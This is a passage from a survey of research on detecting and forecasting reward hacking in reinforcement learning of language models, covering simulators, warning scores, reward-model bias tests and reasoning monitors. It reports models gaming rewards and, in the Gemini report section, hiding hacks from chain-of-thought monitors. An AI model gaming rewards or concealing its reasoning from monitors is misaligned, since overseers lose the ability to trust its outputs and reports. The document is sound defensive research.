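Deng and colleagues found that a policy that exploited the loophole more often at the start could take much longer to reach onset than one that exploited it less. Starting from the same policy, they changed when onset occurred by varying the order of the prompts, the number of responses per prompt or the learning rate. Repeated runs of a single recipe also reached onset at different times.

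Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) describes an experiment in which the starting frequency was a better predictor. The company trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model to write stories about an ancient forest and secretly rewarded one word in each run.

| Rewarded word | Responses with the word at the start | Steps until half of responses had it |
|---|---|---|
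| Whisper | 83.59% | 0 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | more than 100 |

"Tuesday" had reached 47.7% of responses when the run ended at step 100, so its rarity delayed the shortcut but didn't prevent it. The three lowest starting rates match three, two and one occurrences in 640 responses, so the order of those three words could be due to chance.

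The two results are compatible because Prime Intellect changed only the word, while Deng and colleagues compared different policies and recipes. A higher starting frequency probably makes the onset earlier when everything else is equal, as it did when Lyu, Zhao and Qin planted worthless answers at chosen rates. However, other differences between runs can outweigh this effect.

To account for these differences, Deng and colleagues built a simulator that contains no language model. For each training prompt, it stores the probabilities that the policy will answer correctly, exploit the loophole or do something else. At each simulated step, it draws responses to the scheduled prompts from these probabilities and credits each response relative to the others for the same prompt, as GRPO does.

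These credits change the probabilities for all prompts, including those outside the current batch. Part of each update strengthens or weakens the changes training has already made, and another part adds a new push towards or away from correct answers and exploits. The simulator uses real runs to estimate how much rewarding an exploit on one problem raises the probability of exploits on others. It also spreads each update over several steps and scales it with the recipe's learning rate. Because the draws are random, repeated simulations give a range of onsets.

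The researchers fitted the simulator to ten runs of the 0.6-billion-parameter model, all with the same recipe. They then used it to predict the onset for eight recipes on the larger model and compared the predictions with ten real runs of each recipe. As a benchmark, they used five of the ten real runs to predict the median onset of the other five.

| | Simulator | Five real runs |
|---|---|---|
| Average error in the median onset | 11.3% | 23.5% |
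| Rank correlation across recipes | 0.85 | 0.67 |

The simulator could predict a run better than real runs of the same recipe could. Onsets varied so much that the median of five real runs was a noisy estimate, while each simulated median came from 100 trajectories. For the recipe that left the most hack-prone prompts until last, predictions from five real runs were off by 45% on average, and the simulator's by 18%.

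The test makes both methods look slightly more accurate than they are. Each had an error of exactly zero for the recipe with a lower learning rate, probably because none of that recipe's runs reached the threshold. Deng and colleagues assign the last step as the onset when a run never reaches it. Without this recipe, the average errors would be 12.9% and 26.9%.

A more serious limitation is that all eight recipes used the same prompts and the same loophole, which the researchers already knew how to detect. To estimate the starting probabilities, they sampled 1,024 responses to each of the 992 problems, about a million in total. A developer who doesn't know what shortcut to look for couldn't make this estimate, because they couldn't tell which responses to count.

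The simulator was still useful for choosing the order of prompts. Four orders the researchers chose with it reached the onset of hacking 96.6% later on average than four ordinary ones. Starting with easy problems led to an earlier onset than many alternatives. The researchers suggest that this order leaves the hard problems until later, when few correct solutions compete with the exploits. This order would also give the policy high early reward for problems it could already solve, so a developer could see high reward from correct solutions followed by early hacking.

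### A forecast for preference training

In *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) worked with a learned reward model instead of a programming loophole. They tested the formula from the idealized path, in which a feature spreads in proportion to its covariance with the reward.

They retrained a reward model to make eight edited versions, which gave more or less reward to headers and bold text, list markers, closing summaries and lists of resources. They then sampled responses from six partly trained policies with 1.7 billion parameters. For each version and policy, they calculated the covariance between each feature and the change in reward. They fixed these covariances as forecasts before starting 54 runs, in which each policy trained for 200 steps with each edited version and, for comparison, with an unedited one.

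The forecasts agreed across the six policies on 20 changes, and predicted the direction of all 20 correctly. They also explained 82% of the changes in headers, lists and length. Under a rule set in advance, the researchers excluded two of the eight versions because 48% and 30% of their responses had reached the length limit. The 82% figure therefore doesn't cover the runs in which length grew out of control.

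They used the same method to forecast how each edit would change the gap between the proxy reward and the scores of two stronger reward models. Over the first 30 steps, the forecasts ranked the edits accurately, with a rank correlation of 0.94. By step 200, the ranking had reversed. This happened with both GRPO and RLOO, a similar algorithm. When they tested three realistic upgrades of the reward model instead of planted changes, the order stayed the same.

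This is a problem for any early warning sign. Even if a steep start identified the runs with the most hacking in the first 30 steps, those might not be the runs with the most hacking by step 200. In an exploratory analysis, the researchers linked the reversal to how much further some policies had moved. The stronger reward models may share biases with the proxy, so the gap is only an estimate of how much reward came from shortcuts.

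### Questioning the policy

In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) computed a warning score from the policy's own answers. They trained coding models with GRPO on an incomplete set of tests with three known loopholes. At each checkpoint, they showed the model the same programs, which passed the incomplete tests but failed the full ones, and asked whether each program was correct, whether the tests would accept it, and what weakness it used. The score is the share of programs for which the model's answers showed a good grasp of all three.

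In the main experiment, with a 14-billion-parameter model, the score passed 0.35 at around step 124. Onset came at around step 164. These researchers define onset as two consecutive evaluations in which at least 25% of outputs exploit the tests. The 40-step lead depends on the 0.35 threshold, which they call descriptive. They did not choose it on one set of runs and test it on another.

A comparison of checkpoints with similar current behaviour is more convincing. Among checkpoints where fewer than 5% of outputs were exploits, the average exploit rate 20 steps later was 5% if the warning score was low and 37% if it was high. The score therefore provided information that the current exploit rate did not. The comparison used 200 checkpoints, but neighbouring checkpoints from the same run are similar, so they provide less evidence than 200 separate runs would.

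The same experiment shows that early reward could be a poor guide, since the early gains included real improvement even though training ended in severe hacking. The share of tests passed in the full set, which the researchers used to measure true quality, rose to a peak of 49% at about step 100. It then fell to 12%, while the share passed in the incomplete set climbed to 86%.

A high warning score also doesn't mean that hacking will follow. Beigi and colleagues copied the model at step 180 and trained the copy with the full tests as the reward. Exploits fell from 40% of outputs to 3%, but the warning score stayed at about 0.73. When the researchers brought back the incomplete tests, exploits returned to 25% of outputs in only 22 steps. The score evidently measures whether the policy has learned how to exploit the tests.

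### The trend in a rare behaviour

Developers could act earlier if they could estimate how likely an exploit is before it appears often enough to count. In 2026, the research group EleutherAI tried to do this by steering a model towards exploits, counting how often it produced them, and correcting for how unlikely the model was to start in that direction without steering.

The estimates were far too low early in training. At the first checkpoint, the estimated probability was about 3 in a billion, but the model exploited the tests in about 3 of every 10,000 attempts. Some later estimates were above 1, so they were not valid probabilities. Developers therefore could not use such an estimate to certify that a run was safe.

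The trend in the estimates was more useful. The researchers looked at 16 cases, each pairing a model with a type of exploit. They fitted a line to the estimates from the first few checkpoints and used its slope to predict whether the exploit rate would ever exceed 10%. With slightly more checkpoints, the AUC rose from 0.90 to 1.00, so every case where the exploit emerged had a steeper slope than every case where it didn't.

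This is the closest any of these studies came to testing an early slope, but the slope is that of the estimated probability of an exploit, not of the reward. There was no reward curve because the researchers trained the models on example solutions with supervised learning.

EleutherAI also acknowledges that the prediction task was easy. All six positive cases came from a model trained on examples of exploits, while eight of the ten negative cases came from control training on other data. The two negative cases from the exploit-trained model both had gentler slopes than its six positive cases, which would happen one time in 28 if the eight were ordered at random. That is encouraging, but all eight cases come from one training run.

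Even on this easy task, not every trend predicted better than guessing. The slope of the probability that the model gave to example exploits had an AUC of 0.50 at the first cutoff and 0.45 at the second.

Many of the early exploits also looked accidental. At checkpoint 15, the reasoning in 62.5% of the exploiting responses contained no word such as "cheat" or "bypass", compared with 16.7% at checkpoint 44. A monitor that searched the reasoning for such words would have missed most of the early cases.

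### An early-warning classifier

*When RLHF Fails* (Abahana, 2026) uses measurements that many developers could record during preference training. The policies were about the size of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, and most were trained with PPO. Abahana compared the responses to 64 prompts at successive checkpoints, which gave 1,920 transitions. A transition counts as reward hacking if the proxy reward rises but the main judge, a Claude model that rates helpfulness from 1 to 10, gives a lower score.

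A logistic regression then predicted which transitions would be hacking, using only measurements from the earlier checkpoint. These included the proxy reward, two judges' scores, the KL divergence, and the response's length and repetitiveness. The regression's AUC was 0.821.

This sounds better than the result would be in practice, because only 6.6% of the test transitions were hacking. The model's recall was 0.789, the share of hacking transitions that it flagged, and its precision was 0.167, the share of flagged transitions that were hacking. For every 1,000 transitions, that gives:

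| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 52 | 14 | 66 |
| Not reward hacking | 260 | 674 | 934 |
| Total | 312 | 688 | 1,000 |

Reviewers would have to check almost a third of all transitions to find four-fifths of the hacking ones, and five out of six flags would be false alarms. A transition without a flag would have only a 2% chance of being hacking. As in the earlier example with steep and gentle starts, the important figure is the change in probability. Here, a flag raises the probability of hacking from 6.6% to 16.7%. Abahana recommends using the model to decide which prompts and checkpoints to review first.

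The choice of threshold matters as much as the AUC. A random forest classifier had an AUC of 0.813, nearly the same as the logistic regression's, but its recall was only 0.105. Of the about 38 hacking transitions in the test data, the logistic regression found about 30 and the random forest about four.

The test was also lenient. Abahana split the transitions at random, so transitions from the same prompt or run could end up on both sides of the split. Each prompt appears in about 30 transitions, and 38 of the 64 prompts had more than one hacking transition. A model could do well by recognizing which prompts or runs tended to produce hacking, which wouldn't help with new ones. A stricter test would hold out entire prompts and runs.

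Regression to the mean is another possible explanation. Even if the policy hasn't changed, a judge score that is unusually high by chance will probably be followed by a lower one on the same prompt, and an unusually low proxy reward by a higher one. A drop in judge score together with a rise in proxy reward meets the definition of reward hacking. The fitted model matches this pattern, since a high earlier judge score was its strongest predictor of future hacking, and a low earlier proxy reward also raised the predicted risk.

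To see how large the effect could be, suppose the policy is frozen and every response gets a fresh judge score and proxy reward, which are unrelated and normally distributed. A quarter of transitions would then count as hacking. If the earlier judge score was one standard deviation above average and the earlier proxy reward one below, the probability of counting as hacking would be 71% (0.84 × 0.84). If the judge score was one below and the proxy reward one above, it would be 2.5%.

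A classifier that made the best use of these two scores would have an AUC of 0.82 without detecting any change in the policy. This matches Abahana's result only by coincidence, because the real data is not pure noise. Neither score changed in 748 of the 1,920 transitions. But the example shows that chance variation alone can produce an AUC of this size. Scoring several responses to each prompt at both checkpoints would reduce the problem.

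The definition is also loose, because a tiny fall in the judge's score is enough to meet it. When Abahana required changes of at least 0.2, hacking transitions fell from 127 to 86. A rise in proxy reward with a fall in judged quality doesn't identify any particular shortcut feature.

### Finding the onset in finished logs

Forecasting a shortcut is harder than finding out afterwards when it appeared. Wang and colleagues built the CHERRL environment, with known biases planted in the judge, and used it to compare detectors on the six runs that had an onset of shortcut use. They gave the detectors the prompts, outputs and training steps, but not the separate clean score.

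For this purpose, the researchers built a language-model agent that compares early and late outputs, guesses which feature has changed, and measures how common it is at steps in between. The agent then searches more closely around the point where the feature begins to spread. The fixed monitors were much simpler. At each of 16 evenly spaced steps, a language model examined three responses and their reasoning for signs of hacking, without comparing them with other steps. One version also received the combined reward score used to train the policy.

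| Detector | Onsets missed | Average error when found |
|---|---|---|
| Specialized agent, two versions | 0 of 6 | 20 and 28 steps |
| General coding agents, four versions | 0 of 6 | 33 to 70 steps |
| Fixed monitor | 3 of 6 | 72 steps |
| Fixed monitor with reward score | 3 of 6 | 100 steps |

The fixed monitors missed all three health runs. In one of them, the judge rewarded a friendly closing line, which looks harmless in a single answer and becomes suspicious only when it starts to appear in almost every answer. A monitor that examines each step separately can't detect this change.

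Giving the monitor the reward scores didn't help, but this is weak evidence about reward curves. The monitor was given scores for only three responses at each of 16 steps, which provide a very rough picture of the curve. Its estimates also typically shifted by more than 100 steps when the researchers repeated the evaluation. The specialized agent had access to the scores too, and nobody tested it without them.

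The agent was better at finding when the shortcut began than at identifying what it was. In a health run, one version dated the onset of self-praise to within one step of the reference but misdescribed the shortcut as a formatting template. When allowed only a few searches, the agent often dated the onset far too late, when the shortcut was already obvious.

All six test runs contained hacking, so the comparison doesn't measure how often the agent raises false alarms, and a developer couldn't use it to calculate how likely a shortcut is when the agent reports one. The agent also needs outputs from late in the run to compare with the early ones, so it can't warn of a shortcut during the first gains.

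### The reward curve as a predictor

Ghosh, Nimmaturi and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable GRPO*, studied the shape of the reward curve itself. They derived a simplified model of GRPO in which average reward follows

R(t) = R_∞ − (R_∞ − R₀)(1 + ωt)e^(−ωt)

R₀ is the starting reward, R_∞ is the level at which it settles, and ω sets the speed. The curve starts flat, is steepest at t = 1/ω, and then levels off. The flat start comes from the optimizer's momentum and from training on responses generated by a slightly older policy. The maximum slope is (R_∞ − R₀)ω/e, so it depends only on the total gain and the speed.

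The researchers trained three models on school-level mathematics problems, each with groups of 4 and 16 responses. The formula fitted the training reward with an R² of at least 0.91 in all six settings. To look for hacking, they compared how the training reward and the reward on new problems changed during training. In two of the settings with groups of 4, the reward on new problems lagged behind, which they interpret as a sign of hacking. The training curves in these two settings had the same general shape as those in the other four.

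If that interpretation is right, the shape of the curve did not reveal the hacking. The check is uncertain, though, because it uses fitted values for the start and end of each curve, and the formula fitted the rewards on new problems poorly in the two suspicious settings, partly because the researchers measured those rewards only every 100 steps. The same program also scored both sets of answers, so a policy that exploited a flaw in it would have done well on both.

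In another set of Prime Intellect's runs, the model earned reward for following writing instructions and, secretly, for using the word "silver". The word reached half of the responses after 38 steps when the instructions were so demanding that the model almost never earned reward for them, after 47 or 51 steps when they were so easy that it followed them perfectly from the start, and after 58 or 77 steps when it could steadily get better at following them. The shortcut thus came later in the runs with more legitimate improvement, the opposite of what one would expect if early gains were a warning sign. This is only a hint, since each figure appears to come from a single run.

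*EvalStop* proposes a stopping rule that doesn't use the reward curve. It ends a run after several consecutive falls in a separate evaluation score. In a simulation, the rule had a precision of 98% and a recall of 99%, and it stopped 1.5% of healthy runs. Simple rules based on training loss or a fixed amount of progress did much worse. But the test didn't involve training any language models, and the result depends on how closely the simulated evaluation scores resemble real ones.

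Deng and colleagues plan to release the rewards and detected exploits at every step of their 325 runs. Researchers could use these records to measure the early reward slope, before exploits become common, and check whether steeper runs of the same recipe reach onset sooner. To be more useful than an exploit count, the slope would also have to predict onset better than the number of exploits already present at that point.

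## Tests that measure reliance on a feature directly

A developer who sees reward climb steeply can test for a shortcut instead of forecasting one. They can generate new answers from an early checkpoint, then score those answers with both the reward model and other evaluators. Most such tests work only if someone has already guessed which feature to look for.

### Splitting the reward gain

One cheap test splits the gain into a part that comes from longer answers and a part that remains among answers of similar length. Singhal and colleagues did this for whole PPO runs, but it works equally well on the first 50 steps, with answers to the same prompts from the starting policy and an early checkpoint. Here is an invented example with two length groups:

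| Length | Share before | Reward before | Share after | Reward after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 200 tokens | 80% | 1.0 | 30% | 1.1 |
| 200 tokens or more | 20% | 2.0 | 70% | 2.5 |
| All answers | 100% | 1.20 | 100% | 2.08 |

The total gain is 0.88. Short answers gained 0.1 and long ones 0.5. Weighted by the shares before training, the gain at similar length is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.18, or 20% of the total. Weighted by the shares after training, it is 0.38, or 43%. The rest comes from half of the answers moving into the long group. Neither weighting is more correct, so it is best to report both.

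Wide groups can hide a length effect. If the long answers in this example grew from 250 to 500 tokens, any reward for that growth would appear as a gain at similar length. Narrower groups reduce the problem but require more answers, and they fail when answers before and after training hardly overlap in length, as on WebGPT.

A reward gain among answers of similar length may also come from a different shortcut. If the policy learned to put headings in every answer, reward would rise for both short and long answers. Grouping by several features at once quickly becomes impractical, since five features with three levels each make 243 groups.

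Pooling answers to different prompts causes a subtler error. Some prompts call for long answers that also tend to receive high rewards, so length and reward can be correlated across a dataset even if length doesn't affect how the reward model compares answers to the same prompt. Only these within-prompt comparisons affect what the policy learns.

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, found this problem in a published correction for length bias, which fits a curve to reward against length and subtracts it. The correction appeared to work when they pooled all AlpacaEval prompts, as the average size of the correlation between reward and length across five reward models fell from 0.316 to 0.037. Within prompts, however, the four strongest reward models favoured shorter answers after the correction, and for three of them the correlation was larger in size than before.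 On school-level mathematics problems, all five favoured longer answers.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework that starts with a trait and quantitatively describes the training pressures that make it more common during reinforcement learning.

### Counterfactual pairs

Answers that differ in length usually differ in other ways too. A developer can isolate one feature by changing only that feature in an answer and seeing whether the reward changes.

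*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested reliance on length, list structure, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness, with 100 queries for each. A language model rewrote an answer to exaggerate the feature, then rewrote the result to remove it. The researchers compared these two rewrites with each other, so side effects of rewriting, such as tidier grammar, should appear in both.

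The *skew rate* is the share of pairs in which a model scores the exaggerated version higher. The *miscalibration rate* is the share in which the model's choice differs from the majority choice of three human judges. Four reward models trained on the same preference data had an average miscalibration rate of 39.4%. The rate was above 50% for jargon and vagueness.

A feature can have a high skew and a low miscalibration rate. Models preferred the version with lists 89.5% of the time, but people liked lists about as much, so structure had the lowest miscalibration rate of the five features, at 12.6%. Skew measures reliance on a feature, and only the comparison with people suggests whether that reliance is a mistake.

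The researchers also examined 2,500 pairs from the reward models' training data. When only one response in a pair contained jargon, annotators had chosen that response 54.4% of the time. The trained models' error was large even though this correlation was weak, and the study doesn't establish that the correlation caused the error.

The figures are fairly imprecise. With 100 human-judged pairs per feature, a miscalibration rate of 40% has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points.

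### Edits that change more than intended

A counterfactual test also requires that the edit leaves the answer's quality unchanged, which is hard to guarantee. In the paper's example of a length edit, the short answer lists three benefits of exercise. The long one adds information about jogging, cycling and a minimum of 30 minutes a day, and uses more technical vocabulary. If a reward model scored the longer answer higher, the reason could be its length, its content or its jargon.

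Rewriting twice doesn't remove this problem, because the second rewrite may cut the added facts when it shortens the answer. Human judgments help more, because if the extra facts make an answer better, people should prefer it too, and the model's preference won't count as miscalibrated. Edits can also hide a bias, since a clumsy rewrite might lower the reward enough to cancel a bonus for length.

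Developers can check for such side effects with placebo edits, such as replacing words with close synonyms. If these change the reward nearly as much as adding bullet points does, the test provides little evidence about the effect of bullet points.

Bharadwaj and colleagues also used counterfactual pairs to correct the reward models, fine-tuning them on pairs in which the originally chosen response is preferred to an exaggerated version of the rejected one. Average miscalibration fell to 32.5%, mostly through improvements on jargon and vagueness, while scores on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, hardly changed. But miscalibration rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for structure and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy. The researchers attribute these increases to overcorrection, since the models had favoured neither feature more than people did.

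### Sensitivity during training

The DynaCF method of Liu and colleagues repeats a counterfactual test throughout the training of a reward model. Before training, a set of rules produces variants of each chosen response with less formatting, padding or stock phrasing. During training, the method compares the margin m between the original chosen response and the rejected one with the margin m′ after the edit:

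sensitivity = average of |m − m′| + μ × share of edits that make m′ negative

weight of the pair = max(0.1, 1 − sensitivity)

Here μ sets an extra penalty for edits that reverse the preference. If removing the formatting lowers the margin from 1.2 to 0.9, the sensitivity is 0.3 and the pair keeps 70% of its weight. If the margin falls to −0.1, the pair keeps only 10%.

Liu and colleagues varied how often they measured sensitivity while training a 4-billion-parameter reward model. They tested accuracy on RM-Bench, whose hard pairs match a correct answer with a wrong one that is better presented.

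| When they measured sensitivity | Accuracy, all pairs | Accuracy, hard pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Never (ordinary training) | 69.0% | 41.3% |
| Once, before training | 66.4% | 38.5% |
| Once, after warm-up | 67.7% | 40.2% |
| At the longest interval tested | 70.6% | 44.1% |
| Throughout training | 73.1% | 50.0% |

Correction based on a single early measurement made the model worse than no correction. The researchers think this happened because a reward model has not formed its preferences before training, so early scores flag reliable pairs and miss others that become a problem later. A test of the first steps may therefore measure the model's reliance at that moment correctly but still be a poor guide to which pairs will encourage shortcuts later.

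The method reduced the harm from presentation but did not make the model good at disregarding it. Even the best version scored only 50.0% on hard pairs, the same as guessing.

The sensitivity score also depends on the scale of the rewards. If every reward doubles, the average change in margin doubles too, even though the model's reliance on formatting relative to everything else is the same. Margins usually grow during training, so a developer who plots sensitivity over time should divide it by the average margin. Otherwise the score may rise even when the model's relative reliance on formatting hasn't.

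Liu and colleagues edited only the chosen responses, and they acknowledge that their rules may sometimes remove useful information or leave part of the cue in place. When the rules produced no valid variant, the method set the pair's sensitivity to zero, which treats an untested pair as safe.

These experiments test reward models. With DPO, a developer can test the policy itself with the same pairs, because the implicit reward can be computed for any response.

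### Second evaluators and ensembles

A second evaluator can help when nobody knows which feature to edit. The developer scores answers from successive checkpoints with an evaluator that wasn't used in training. If the proxy reward rises while the second score stays flat, the policy has probably learned something that only the proxy rewards. The test doesn't identify the feature, and the scores may also diverge because the second evaluator is worse.

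An ensemble goes further by averaging several reward models, in the hope that their errors cancel. How well this works depends on how similar the errors are. Suppose each of k reward models has an error of the same variance, and any two errors have correlation ρ. The variance of the average error, as a fraction of a single model's, is

ρ + (1 − ρ)/k

Averaging five reward models reduces the error variance to 20% of a single model's if their errors are independent, but only to 68% if the errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.6. At that correlation, no number of models can bring it below 60%. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein et al., 2024) concludes that reward model ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

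Later work suggests that evaluators share many errors. Bharadwaj and colleagues tested three commercial language models, from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, as judges. The models preferred the sycophantic answer in roughly 75 to 85% of pairs, compared with about 50% for people. Taking a majority vote among the models could strengthen this bias. If three judges each prefer the sycophantic answer 80% of the time and decide independently, the majority prefers it about 90% of the time.

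Reward models built on the same language model can also share errors because they use some of the same internal features. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *SteerRM*, identified ten features that respond to formatting in one reward model based on Llama 3.1 8B, then switched off the same ten in five other reward models with that base. Accuracy on hard RM-Bench pairs rose in all five, by between 1.3 and 28.4 percentage points. All five had evidently been using some of these features to reward formatting, so an ensemble of them would probably have favoured it too.

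Agreement among evaluators is therefore better evidence when they have different base models and different training data. Even then, they may all have learned from annotators with the same tastes. For features such as sycophancy, where language models and people differ so much, a small sample of human judgments may be more informative than several more AI judges.

### Features inside the reward model

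SteerRM finds its formatting features with a *sparse autoencoder*, a separate network that re-expresses a model's internal activity in terms of many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Some of these features have a recognizable meaning, such as one in the third layer that responds to the asterisks marking bold text.

Sun and colleagues generated 500 pairs of answers with the same words, one with formatting marks and one without. They looked for features that were consistently more active on the formatted version, then switched off the top ten while the reward model scored other answers. Across six reward models, accuracy rose by an average of 7.3 points on hard pairs and fell by 5.1 points on easy pairs, where the correct answer usually has better formatting. Accuracy fell by only 1.0 point when both answers had the same formatting, so switching off the features seems to have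 left most of the models' judgment of content intact.

The change in the accuracy gap between easy and hard pairs gives a rough idea of how much of the bias the ten features carried. On average, accuracy was 42 points higher on easy pairs than on hard ones before the intervention and about 30 points higher afterwards, so more than two-thirds of the gap remained. Some of the remaining gap may come from other differences in style, and some from formatting that these features didn't capture.

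The researchers also tried a simpler intervention, subtracting the average difference in activity between formatted and plain answers, but average accuracy fell to between 47.6% and 59.5%. This apparently removed information about content as well as formatting, which is why they needed the autoencoder.

The autoencoders came from the base language model and reconstructed the reward models' activity well only in the first ten layers, so the search covered only those layers. Most of the formatting features were in layers 1 to 3. A more abstract shortcut, such as agreeing with the user's mistaken premise, might depend mainly on later layers, where this search would miss it.

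Sun and colleagues also tested the method on politeness. Adding polite phrases to the rejected answers lowered one reward model's accuracy from 65.5% to 61.0%, and the intervention raised it to 66.0%. As with formatting, the researchers chose the feature first and then looked for its internal representation. Developers could in principle use an autoencoder to help find an unexpected bias by ranking all its features by how much they raise the reward and inspecting the top ones, but the researchers did not test this.

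### The direction of the updates

Changes in the policy's weights might reveal a shortcut that nobody has named. In *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026) subtracted the starting weights from the current ones and found the main output direction of the change in each weight matrix. They then compared the directions at steps 20 and 80 on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated.

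In one experiment, a 3-billion-parameter model was trained on mathematics problems. In the clean run, the similarity averaged around 0.8 in nearly every type of weight matrix. In a run with a loophole in the prompt, the average was about 0.2 lower, and in some individual layers the similarity fell below 0.1.

This signal would have come too late to be a warning. In the run with the loophole, the proxy reward levelled off near 0.9 within about 50 steps, so the policy was already exploiting the loophole heavily by step 80. True quality, measured without the loophole, peaked at 0.505 but fell to 0.190 by the end of the first pass through the data and to zero by the end of the second.

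The steep early rise in this run came largely from a shortcut. The researchers also trained versions in which they restricted each update to directions learned from a short period of clean training. In these runs, proxy reward rose more slowly, the policy hacked less, and true quality stayed above 0.5 through both passes. But the comparison doesn't show that speed would identify a shortcut in other runs, because the loophole here offered nearly full reward for little effort, and the restriction changed what the policy could learn as well as how fast reward rose.

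A policy might also change direction without learning a shortcut, for example if it first learns to state its answer clearly and then learns to solve harder problems. To rule this out, researchers would need to examine clean runs that teach several skills. Deng and colleagues compared one clean run with one hacking run, and they knew about the loophole beforehand. The measurement doesn't require anyone to name a shortcut, but nobody has yet shown that it can detect an unknown one.

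### Reading the written reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before answering. A monitor, usually another language model, can search this text for signs of a planned shortcut. This can reveal exploits that developers didn't anticipate, if they appear in the reasoning.

Training can remove this evidence. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small run, not part of any production model, in which training put direct pressure on the model's written reasoning. During training, hacking-related terms became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while hacking-related features in the model's solutions became 26% more common. The share of hacks the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

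Suppose that the number of hacks also rose by 26%, from 1,000 to 1,260. The number mentioned in the reasoning would then have fallen from 888 to about 801, while the number not mentioned would have risen from 112 to about 459. A developer whose monitor counted only the mentioned hacks would have concluded that hacking had fallen by about 10%.

Google also examined a comparable run in which the training process no longer had access to the reasoning. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, which is good evidence that the pressure on the reasoning caused the decline. Cheng (2026) quotes these results in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* and adds that Gemini models are generally better than OpenAI's at controlling what they write in their reasoning. The size of the effect may therefore differ between model families.

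Even without such pressure, reading a policy's reasoning is a weak test for many of the shortcuts that preference training encourages. A policy can drift towards longer answers because the updates reinforce them, even if it never reasons about length. The test may also be weakest early in a run. In EleutherAI's experiments, most early exploits contained no word that suggested cheating.

### When a fix moves the bias elsewhere

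If a developer adds a length penalty because the policy relies on length, the policy may start relying on another feature instead, which repeating the length test would not detect. Lamparth and colleagues call this *reward bias substitution*.

The experiment used GRPO to train Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with a public reward model, subtracting a penalty from the reward for every 100 tokens. Each setting had four runs of 600 steps. The table compares the runs without a penalty with those with the largest penalty.

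| | No length penalty | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Mean length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (AUC) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open-ended trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

The penalty shortened the answers as intended, but it also made the policy more confident and less accurate on trivia questions. Multiple-choice accuracy didn't change, so a developer who checked only length and a multiple-choice benchmark would have missed the problem. Training without the penalty left confidence and trivia accuracy at their original levels, so the penalty caused both changes.

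Lamparth and colleagues argue that a length penalty discourages hedging and that reward models give confident answers higher scores. The length penalty might be enough by itself to make answers more confident, because cutting phrases such as "I'm not certain" is an easy way to save words. A run with the length penalty as its only reward would help to separate the two effects. If confidence rose just as much in that run, the reward model's scores would not be needed to explain the result.

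The covariance formula for the idealized path shows how substitution can happen even if a fix removes exactly the bias it targets. Suppose a reward model gives one point for each standard deviation of extra length and half a point for each standard deviation of extra confidence. If both features are normally distributed, then at λ = 1 the average confidence has changed by its covariance with the reward:

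change in confidence = ρ × (reward for length) + 0.5

Here ρ is the correlation between length and confidence among the reference policy's answers to the same prompt. The developer's fix sets the reward for length to zero and leaves the reward for confidence unchanged.

| Correlation ρ | Change in confidence before the fix | Change in confidence after the fix |
|---|---|---|
| −0.6 | −0.1 | +0.5 |
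| 0 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| +0.6 | +1.1 | +0.5 |

In the first row, longer answers contain more hedging, so the reward for length had been suppressing confidence. Once the fix removes that reward, confidence rises by half a standard deviation. In the last row, the same fix reduces the growth in confidence. All three cases use the same reward model and fix, and differ only in the reference policy.

Lamparth and colleagues prove more generally that no score computed on a fixed set of evaluation responses can always distinguish a successful fix from one that moves the bias or removes something useful, even if the evaluator knows the true quality of every response. They construct four reference policies for which all such scores are the same but the trained policies differ. In an earlier comparison they cite, the reward model with the highest RewardBench score produced the weakest PPO policy.

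They also prove that a developer can distinguish these outcomes by examining answers from policies trained with the original reward and with the corrected one. The developer has to measure the changes in true quality and in every other shortcut feature. Of 30 published methods for reducing bias, none had all of these measurements reported. Twelve were shown to improve the policy's answers, but their effects on the other features were not reported.

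Lamparth and colleagues recommend trying a fix on at least two reference policies, with best-of-N sampling or a short training run, and tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy. In 14,375 answers to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong, the answers that sided with the person asking were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after the researchers controlled for model and prompt. A length penalty might therefore also favour agreement, although sycophancy did not change significantly in their GRPO runs.

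Correcting several biases at once addresses more possible shortcuts than correcting one, but not all of them. PRISM, the method of Ye and colleagues, penalizes correlation between the reward and each feature on a list. It also requires a larger margin on pairs whose responses are similar in those features, so that the reward model has to learn what else separates them. The policy can still learn to rely on a feature that isn't on the list, so a clean test result rules out reliance only on the features tested.

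### The tests compared

The table also includes two tests from earlier sections: retraining with a length correction and predicting the chosen response from style alone. The cost estimates are rough and assume that the developer has kept the checkpoints and has access to the reward model.

| Test | Cost | Must someone name the feature first? | Known failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting the reward gain | Low | Yes | Answers may not overlap in length; other shortcuts count as improvement; pooling prompts can hide a bias |
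| Style-only classifier on preference data | Low | Yes, as a list of style features | Shows which shortcuts the data offers, but not which ones the policy learned |
| Counterfactual pairs | Low, or moderate with human judges | Yes | Edits can change quality or several features at once |
| Repeated sensitivity tests (DynaCF) | Moderate | Yes, to write the editing rules | Early scores can mislead; scores grow with the scale of the reward |
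| Second evaluator | Low to moderate | No | Misses shared biases and doesn't identify the feature |
| Ensemble of reward models | Moderate to high | No | Shared errors don't cancel |
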